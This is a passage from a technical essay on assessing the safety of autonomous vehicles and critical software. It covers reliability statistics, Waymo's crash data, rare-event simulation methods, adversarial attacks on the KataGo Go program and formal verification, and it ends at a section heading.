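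In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
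| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Finding and fixing faults during testing does not shorten the required testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% by its sixth version. If it had kept improving at that rate, it would have needed 17 fixes to reach one failure per billion hours, even when handling only one input a minute. Finding the last of those faults would have taken about 22 billion tests, which would last 42 years at a thousand times normal speed.

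Real programs may improve more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure increased less than fourfold.

Engineers can also run three separately written programs and use the majority output. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the programmers may make the same mistakes, and showing that they haven't would require measuring how often two programs fail together, a rate as low as the one the engineers could not measure before. The 1993 version of Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time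 Software* reaches the same conclusion about both methods.

Cars face a less demanding standard than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 270 per billion hours, which takes far less driving to check than the aviation standard of one failure per billion hours. To show that it met the aviation standard, a fleet would need to drive 3 billion hours, or 75 billion miles, without a failure.

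### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's formula uses no information about a car except the miles it has driven. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because nobody would put a car on the road without first taking many precautions to make it safe. Bayesian inference can take these precautions into account. It starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results come in.

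Morton and colleagues model a tester's belief with two numbers that work roughly like a count of failures and a count of miles. The tester adds new failures to the first and new miles to the second. With a starting belief equivalent to 100 million failure-free miles, the tester needs only 175 million more to reach 275 million. The tester has in effect credited the car with 100 million miles that nobody drove, so the result depends on whether the earlier evidence justifies them.

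Researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to keep assessors from assuming too much. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 50% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal. The method then uses the least favourable set of starting probabilities that fits this statement.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the assessor has a prior confidence *a* that the death rate is no higher than a goal *g*, and wants to show that it is no higher than a limit *p*. In the least favourable case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only just worse than the limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is within the limit are

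a/(1 − a) × e^((p − g)n).

The table takes the American death rate as the limit and one-tenth of it as the goal.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor needs far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million if the evidence from design and verification is strong, and more if it is weak. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, likewise found that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. It is hard to decide whether 90% is justified. For aircraft, nearly all the confidence has to come from sources other than test flights. If the limit is one failure per billion hours, 5,000 hours of flawless flying improve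 the odds that the aircraft meets it by a factor of at most 1.000005.

The quality of the records matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A less detailed log might record four failures without saying which kind they were. If all four were false alarms, the 95% upper limit on missed dangers would be 6 per 100,000 decisions, but if all four were missed dangers, it would be 18. Salako and Muhammad show that even attempts to use such data cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

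False alarms are also hard to identify. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on the model they use.

Salako and Muhammad also describe a way to put a system into service before the evidence is complete, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with limited use, where existing evidence supports a low chance of failure over a short period. Safe operation then justifies a somewhat larger deployment. This limits the harm if the early confidence was mistaken, but the first users still bear some of the risk.

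### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human rate is known exactly.

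| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The more serious uncertainty is whether the human figures are right, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, but human drivers leave an estimated 32% of injury crashes unreported. The company raises the human figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

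The choice of city for the human benchmark makes a larger difference. After Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local human rate but only 66% below Phoenix's. The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so they compare Waymo with current traffic, not with a careful driver in a new car.

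An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, supports the overall finding. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Some press accounts give 65% for the first figure, but the institute's announcement and the study's abstract both give 68%.

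That figure is based on 64 driverless crashes, which gives a range of roughly 59% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. These figures include crashes without injuries and end in 2024, so they don't directly contradict the larger reductions Waymo reports for the same cities. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

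The average also hides differences between types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear collisions the numbers were 88 and 169, a much smaller improvement. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

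### Injuries and deaths

It is now reasonable to claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets of these cities. The claim is also strong for serious-injury crashes overall, but not for every city. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, meaning its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, an average human fleet would be expected to have only 1.9 over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

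No such claim is possible for deaths. At the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the average. If each of its three crashes in the most serious category had killed one person, the limit would be 2.9. The national average also includes much driving on rural roads and freeways, which differ from city streets. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

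The large reduction in serious injuries gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction contribute to both. But an automated driver may have new kinds of fatal crashes. This is why Waymo counts serious injuries and deaths together; otherwise, a system that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would look safer than it was.

Evidence on deaths may be available soon. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, they would reach 578 million around the end of 2027. If they had been involved in no more than two deaths by then, Waymo could claim a rate below the 2013 American average. Ideally, the comparison would use a local and more recent rate, because human driving also changes. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994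 to 1.09 in 2013.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, partly because dividing them would leave too little data for each. If one unchanged version had driven all 50 million miles in the latest quarter, that would be enough to check its injury rate. Human drivers would have had about 189 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's average rate implies about 34. But 50 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the American average.

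Combining releases can also hide a decline in safety. If the rate of injury crashes had been 0.6 per million miles until March and then doubled, the overall rate for all 271 million miles would have risen only to about 0.7, still 81% below the human rate. Anyone who relies on the record should therefore look at the latest quarter separately.

### The 2026 recalls

In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could enter flooded roads and nearly 3,900 because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. A U.S. recall is the formal procedure for correcting a safety defect, and a manufacturer can often fix software without taking the car off the road. The recalls are compatible with Waymo's good crash record because rare events have little effect on an average.

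Cars can fail every time in a rare situation without visibly changing a fleet's overall safety results. If a car met a flooded road once in every 10 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have had about 27 such encounters. If the cars had driven into the water every time, and somebody had been hurt one time in ten, injury crashes would have risen from 183 to about 186. The reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

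A low average can therefore be accurate even if the car handles some situations badly. For a passenger on an ordinary day, the average may be the more useful figure. But someone deciding whether to run the service during a storm needs to know how the cars behave in floods, and these 27 encounters would be almost the only relevant evidence in 271 million miles.

The crash comparison does not measure safety in the freeway construction zones. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has not yet driven enough on freeways for a statistical comparison. A service that expands to freeways has to build a new record there, even if its city record is good.

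Waymo's interim remedy for the flooding problem was to limit where and when its cars drive, which narrows their operational design domain. This can reduce the risk before the cars can recognise deep water, provided that roads that may flood are identified in time.

The restriction also affects the comparison with human crash rates. Human drivers still drive in storms, and the benchmark, which uses annual mileage, includes their crashes. Keeping Waymo's cars off the roads at those times may therefore improve their crash rate relative to the human rate even if their driving doesn't improve. The cars will also encounter few flooded roads under the restriction, so until they return to roads that may flood, evidence that a permanent fix works will have to come from simulation or a test track. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that finding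 every rare situation on the road is impossible, and the company uses simulation to look for them.

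## Searching for failures in simulation

In a simulator, a tester can create dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen or putting anyone at risk. If the simulator is realistic, one simulated crash is enough to show that the system can fail. To estimate how often it would fail in real traffic, the tester also has to know how often such situations arise there.

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate random encounters in the proportions found in real traffic and count the crashes. As with miles on the road, the precision depends on the number of crashes, and it takes about 100 to bring the standard error down to 10% of the estimated rate. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that requires about 100 million runs. At one second per run, they would take one computer more than three years, and they must be repeated for the next version of the software.

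Nearly all of these runs end safely. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, warns in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that random testing may use almost all its budget on "uninformative safe cases". Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, say that simulating rare failures directly is inefficient and inaccurate. With a million runs instead of 100 million, for example, a tester would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the failure rate as zero.

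### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng distinguish two obstacles. The curse of dimensionality is that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The curse of rarity is that dangerous events are so infrequent that most data contain little information about them.

A large search space and rare informative results are separate difficulties, and either can occur without the other. Go has an enormous number of positions, but every game has a result, so a program can learn something from each one. Testing an emergency brake that fails at one distance in a million involves only one parameter, but random tests will rarely find the failure.

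Because crashes are rare, it is also hard to train a neural network, whether to drive safely or to search for crashes. In each round of training, a program uses a batch of examples to estimate how to adjust the network. If only a share ρ of the examples is informative, the rest add noise to the estimate. Liu and Feng prove that, under an independence assumption, using all the examples gives an estimate with at least 1/ρ times the variance of one based only on the informative examples. If one example in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times larger. The informative examples have to include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also needs to learn what prevents a crash.

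Testing a driving system in simulation involves searching for rare events in scenes with many parameters. Importance sampling is the usual method for rare events, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so most tests that use it have covered short scenes with few road users. Deep learning, the usual method for handling many parameters, learns poorly from rare events.

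### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means simulating dangerous events more often than they occur and weighting the results to recover the true rate. Let P(x) be the probability of an encounter x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester draws n encounters from q and calculates

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/q is the weight of the encounter.

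Suppose a motorcycle cuts in close ahead of the car in one of every 100,000 encounters. The car crashes in 10% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its failure rate is one in a million encounters. If the tester makes half of the simulated encounters cut-ins, cut-ins are 50,000 times as frequent as in real traffic, so each crash is given a weight of 1/50,000. Of 2,000 runs, about 1,000 are cut-ins and about 100 end in a crash. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/50,000) ÷ 2,000, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate, the same as for 100 million runs with cut-ins at their real frequency.

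The choice of q can also hide failures. Suppose another one in 100,000 encounters involves a mattress on the road, and the car crashes in half of those. The true failure rate is now six in a million. If the simulator contains no mattresses, the estimate will stay at one in a million however many runs the tester adds. The formula is valid only if q is above zero for every encounter that can occur and lead to a crash.

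Adding a few mattresses may not solve the problem. If one simulated encounter in 10,000 has a mattress, there is a 90% chance that 2,000 runs include no mattress crash, in which case the estimate is again about one in a million. Most of the remaining sets of runs include one such crash, which has a weight of 1/10 and raises the estimate to about 51 in a million. The method is right on average, but nine testers in ten would report about a sixth of the true rate, with a calculated standard error of only 10%. Checking that the weights of all their runs average about 1, as they should, would not reveal the error, because the missing mattresses would change that average by only 0.00001.

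*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to reduce the number of runs, called subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, one encounter in ten might bring another vehicle within 20 metres, and one in ten of those might bring it within ten metres. If four more stages each have the same probability, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Estimating six probabilities of 10% takes far fewer runs than estimating one probability of one in a million. But the stages have to lead towards the failure, and a car that misses a distant traffic light may never pass through stages based on its distance from other vehicles.

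Testers can also apply importance sampling to a complete driving system. In 2018, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* presented a framework for systems that include neural networks for perception. The framework uses adaptive importance sampling, which adjusts the sampling distribution as results come in.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

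maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a disturbance such as a sensor error, and E is the set of states that count as failures.

The search program starts the simulation and chooses a disturbance. The simulator advances by one step and returns the probability of that step and whether the system has failed. The program repeats this until the run ends, then adds the logarithms of the probabilities to get the logarithm of the probability of the whole path. A run without a failure receives a penalty. Over many runs, the program uses reinforcement learning, which means learning from the rewards that follow its choices, and gradually favours disturbances that lead to likelier failures.

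Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. It hits a pedestrian if its sensors miss the person three times in a row, with a probability of 1/50 each time, or if the pedestrian dashes out suddenly, which happens once in a million crossings. The first path has a probability of (1/50)³, or eight in a million, and a score of −11.7. The second has a score of −13.8. The program should therefore report the three sensor errors, which engineers may be able to prevent.

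The method began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions when aircraft come too close. The researchers simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, compared ACAS X with the older system it was to replace, and reported the failures to its developers. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search program influenced the aircraft only by choosing seeds for the simulator's random number generators, so it could work without access to the simulator's complicated details. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used the method on a simulated car with noisy sensors at a pedestrian crossing.

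A search for the most likely failure can keep returning the same result. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided and to rediscover failures of the same type. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, they found a larger and more varied set of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the problem as a general drawback of searches for individual failures.

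The probability of the most likely failure path is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. In the crossing example, that path has a probability of eight in a million. If a million other failure paths each had a probability of one in a billion, together they would cause a failure in one out of a thousand crossings, and fixing the most likely path would hardly change the rate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

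In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the sampling distribution for importance sampling. The simulated vehicles around the car under test normally behave like vehicles in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre. The weights then correct for this, as in the motorcycle example.

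The network must search a very large space. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle can take one of 31 levels of acceleration or change lanes to either side. With 33 options each, eight vehicles have about 1.4 trillion combinations at every step, nearly all of them harmless.

To make learning possible, the researchers removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together, which is why they call the method dense. They kept a moment only if a safety measure indicated that a crash could follow within a short time, such as one second. In a first experiment, where the network's only task was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

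Estimating a crash rate requires a different reward. For each crash, the network receives a penalty that grows with the crash's weight. A large weight means that the test produces this kind of crash too rarely compared with real traffic, so the network learns to produce it more often, which reduces the variance of the estimate.

Feng and colleagues measured how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

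| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln running open-source driving software drove on a test track while a computer added simulated traffic to the software's input. The figures for ordinary traffic in these rows must be calculations, since nobody could drive 25 million tests on a track.

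The crash rate per test on the two-lane highway was 0.32% in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times the 0.000016% in ordinary traffic. Testing was only 2,100 times faster because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few crashes with large weights can dominate the estimate. The researchers also compared the weighted rate for each type of crash with its rate in 234 million ordinary runs, and the two agreed within the precision of the data. But those ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, too few to check the less common types.

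One variant of the search collected training data with the same policy it was trying to improve. The search appeared to be improving because crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

The estimates also cover only part of what can go wrong on a road. Engineers often divide a scenario into six layers, and this work mainly varied two, road geometry and moving objects. It left out weather, for example. A 2,100-fold speed-up lets a tester estimate the simulator's crash rate sooner, but it adds no information about conditions the simulator lacks.

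### Generating dangerous traffic

Many newer programs create dangerous scenarios using models trained on recorded traffic, often by starting from a recorded scene and changing how the other vehicles behave. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) points out that many recordings are poorly suited to this. In one large public dataset, the recording vehicle never moves in 20% of the scenes, and in 30% no other road user comes within ten metres. Its method therefore also generates the starting scene, using a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples.

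Generated vehicles may also behave in ways real ones wouldn't. *RCG* (2025) guides the search with patterns from real crashes. Driving programs trained on its scenarios had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven evaluations. That suggests the scenarios are useful for training, though it doesn't show that they cover most real crashes.

*SaFeR* (2026) restricts its search to feasible situations, such as a parked car that pulls out just as the tested car arrives. Its first evaluation counts collisions with a car that replays a recorded drive and cannot react. A collision here shows that the generated vehicle created a conflict, but finding out whether a driving system would have avoided the collision requires a second test with a car that responds.

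Systems that rely on cameras also need realistic images. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reconstructs real places in three dimensions and adds a threatening vehicle.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed places | 53 |
| Attempted interactions | 1,060 |
| Interactions with a feasible path for the threatening vehicle | 979 |
| Selected for variety | 259 |
| Accepted after quality checks | 188 |

Each reconstruction took about an hour, so reconstructing the whole set took a little over two days of computing. However, the 188 tests come from only 53 places, so they could easily miss a failure that depends on the road layout.

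A tester cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of generated crashes without also knowing how likely each scenario is in real traffic. Importance sampling requires these probabilities, but a program built to produce dangerous scenes may not provide them.

### Crashes no car could avoid

A search program that gets a reward for every crash can succeed by creating situations where a crash is unavoidable. If another vehicle pulls in 10 metres ahead and is travelling 12 m/s slower, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² will hit it even if it reacts instantly, because the car closes 12 metres on the other vehicle before their speeds match.

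Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore what the tested car can do, and so reject cars that did nothing wrong. They collected results from studies that examined who was responsible for the simulated accidents.

| Source of the traffic | Accidents | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions and constant speeds | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 79% |
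| DriveFuzz | 31 | 32% |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 24% |
| Vehicles controlled by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |

Accident counts can also exaggerate the number of different faults. One program, DoppelTest, generated 330 scenarios, and 52 of them ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct, and the others differed in details that didn't affect the car's driving.

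Tests that are too easy cause the opposite error. In an example from Li and colleagues, two vehicles approach a merge at the same constant speed and collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by ten metres or less. If a tester chose both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignored the other vehicle would pass 81% of the tests.

One approach is to use short scenarios in which the tested car has to give way and everyone else obeys the traffic rules. The other vehicles' movements can then be fixed in advance, which makes it easier to calculate whether the car has any safe response. Li and colleagues rank tests by the size of the set of safe responses available to the car. Tests with a smaller set are harder, and the most useful tests are those in which the set is almost empty. They also recommend that a test should require the car to change its speed, so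 that it can't pass by luck.

*ScenePilot* (2026) similarly separates what is physically possible from what a particular driving system can do. If a car crashes only because it recognises too late that another vehicle is cutting in, the failure is informative because a better system would have avoided it.

Real drivers run stop signs, and a car that never faces this in testing may respond badly even when it has time to brake. Li and colleagues deliberately leave such conditions to other kinds of test. They also tried eight openly available driving systems and found that most behaved too inconsistently for testers to assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier ones of the same kind.

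An engineer looking for flaws to fix should discard unavoidable crashes. But an estimate of how often passengers will be in a crash has to include them at their real frequency. Waymo's comparison with human drivers does this by counting crashes regardless of fault.

### How far the simulator is from the road

A simulator can be wrong about the car, what its sensors receive, or how other people behave, and any of these errors can change a test result. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² but the real one at only 5 m/s². With a speed difference of 12 m/s and a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, the simulated car needs a gap of 16.2 metres to avoid a collision, and the real one needs 18.6 metres. If the gap is 17 metres, the car will pass the simulated test even though it would crash on the road.

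A tester can measure this part of the gap by running the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and on a test track, then comparing stopping distances, reaction times and results. Suppose the results match in 94 of 100 pairs, the car fails only in the simulator in four, and it fails only on the track in two. The last two matter most, because testing only in the simulator would have missed those failures. With only 100 pairs, the true share of such cases could be as high as 7%.

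For sensors, the tester can compare what the car's software detects in real and simulated images of the same scene. *CriticalScenes* includes a related check, which counts a detection as correct if the software places the added vehicle within two metres of its true position. A high detection rate shows that the software can detect the vehicle, but the tester also needs to know whether it makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones.

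The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. A simulator may closely match recorded traffic on speeds, gaps and lane changes and still be wrong about rare events. Liu and Feng warn that even a small absolute error in the probability of dangerous behaviour can be serious. If motorcycles cut in five times per 100,000 encounters on real roads but only once in the simulator, the difference is just 0.004 percentage points, yet the estimated failure rate would be five times too low. Running more simulations would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

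Checking that assumption requires real data. In 100,000 recorded encounters, the tester would expect one cut-in if the simulator is right and five if it isn't, so they might need several hundred thousand encounters to be confident. They would need far more to observe crashes directly, because the cut-ins are ten times as common as the crashes they cause. Looking for the cause instead of the failure doesn't reduce the data needed when the two are equally rare.

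### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In Go, the simulator matches reality exactly, and every game has an undisputed result. If a very strong Go program still has undiscovered weaknesses, an inaccurate simulator can't be the reason.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker could play only legal moves, but during training it could query a copy of KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond.

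The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

The researchers repeated the search against the modified program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

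The attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the updated program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: later versions of KataGo with more training on ring positions, a version put through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

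| Program attacked | Search per move (visits) | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These are selected results, and the attackers differ. The 81% win rate is for an attacker trained with little compute, which did worse when the program searched more. The attacker from the ninth round won only 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but Tseng and colleagues also report a 90% win rate for it. The attack in the first row gets KataGo to give away two stones and then uses the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table use a variation of the ring, and differ mainly in the size and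 location of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the versions in much the same way, but the programs did not generalise from one version to the next.

The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. Finding them was the difficulty, because it took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

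For someone testing a car, these results show that a system can perform extremely well on average and still fail in a whole class of situations, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. The attacker deliberately created positions that normal opponents had rarely or never produced, and most road users are not trying to cause a crash. A failure that only a determined opponent would cause may therefore have little effect on a car's crash rate, although it would matter if someone wanted to attack the car.

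### When a search finds nothing

How much a tester can conclude from finding no failures depends on the power of the search, which is the probability that it would have found a failure of a given kind if one existed.

The Go experiments show that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written attacks on the modified KataGo, and none worked well. A tester who stopped there would have missed the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the program that had been through nine rounds of defence. With 4,096 visits per move, the program lost 4% of games to this attacker, and further training stopped improving the attacker's results. Yet the attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits, which should have made the program harder to beat.

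For independent random tests, it is easy to calculate the chance of detecting failures that occur at a given rate. If the tests find none, that supports an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, just as failure-free miles do on the road. There is no such general formula for an adaptive search, which may find failures much faster than random testing but never visit some parts of the space.

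A tester can measure the power of a search by planting faults in copies of the system and counting the share it finds. If it finds 18 of 20, its power for similar faults is probably between 68% and 99%. The search has to use the same number of runs and the same permitted disturbances as the real test, since changing either can change the result. The measurement applies only to faults like the planted ones. If all 20 affect how the car recognises motorcycles, the tester still doesn't know whether the search would find a failure involving a mattress.

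## Proving properties instead of testing them

A search that finds no failures may still have missed some. Formal verification can prove that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set.

### Why the shortest-path algorithm is always right

At each step, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm picks the unfinished junction with the smallest recorded time and marks it finished. A short proof shows that no route can reach that junction in less time.

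Suppose the times of all junctions finished so far are correct, and the algorithm is about to finish junction U with a recorded time of t minutes. Any other route to U begins among the finished junctions, so there must be a first step where it passes from a finished junction X to an unfinished junction Y.

1. The algorithm checked the street from X to Y when it finished X, so this route can't reach Y sooner than Y's recorded time.
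2. Y's recorded time is at least t, because otherwise the algorithm would have chosen Y instead of U.
3. The rest of the route, from Y to U, takes at least zero minutes.

So no route to U takes less than t minutes. The starting junction's time of zero is correct, so the same argument applies to each later junction in turn. The argument holds for every road network in which no street has a negative travel time, including networks that nobody has built yet.

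Edge weights can be negative if the planner minimises an electric car's battery use, because the car recharges on descents. Suppose the direct road to B uses 2 units of charge, the road to C uses 3, and the descent from C to B returns 2. The algorithm fixes B's total at 2 units, although the route through C uses only 1.

A program that implements the algorithm can also have bugs that the proof does not rule out. For example, if a programmer stores times in seconds as 16-bit numbers, the program cannot represent a drive longer than about 18 hours.

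### The shortest tour of 81,998 bars

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. Nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, but mathematicians have solved some enormous ones. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a walk of 178 days, with a proof that none of the other possible tours, of which there are about 2 × 10^367,308, would save even one second. The researchers did the computations between December 2024 and March 2025.

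A program called LKH searched for short tours. The length of any tour is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Another program, Concorde, calculated lower limits on that length. When a tour's length equals the lower limit, the tour is optimal.

A small example shows how a lower limit can rule out tours that nobody has examined. Suppose there are three bars in each of two villages. Walking between bars in the same village takes 1 minute, and walking between villages takes 10. Every tour has six walks, one from each bar to the next, so it takes at least 6 minutes. Two separate loops, one in each village, would take exactly 6 minutes, but a tour has to connect all the bars, so it must cross between the villages at least twice. This raises the limit to 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 minutes. A 24-minute tour is easy to find, so none of the 60 possible tours is shorter.

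Concorde's cutting-plane method adds such restrictions step by step. It uses linear programming, which minimises a total under linear constraints, and lets the solution include fractions of a road. Each new restriction excludes some solutions that are not real tours but never excludes a real one, so the lower limit stays valid as it rises.

The proof applies only to a table of 3.4 billion estimated walking times. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Data* explains that each time is the same in both directions, whereas people walk more slowly uphill. A different tour might therefore be quicker on foot.

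### Model checking and state explosion

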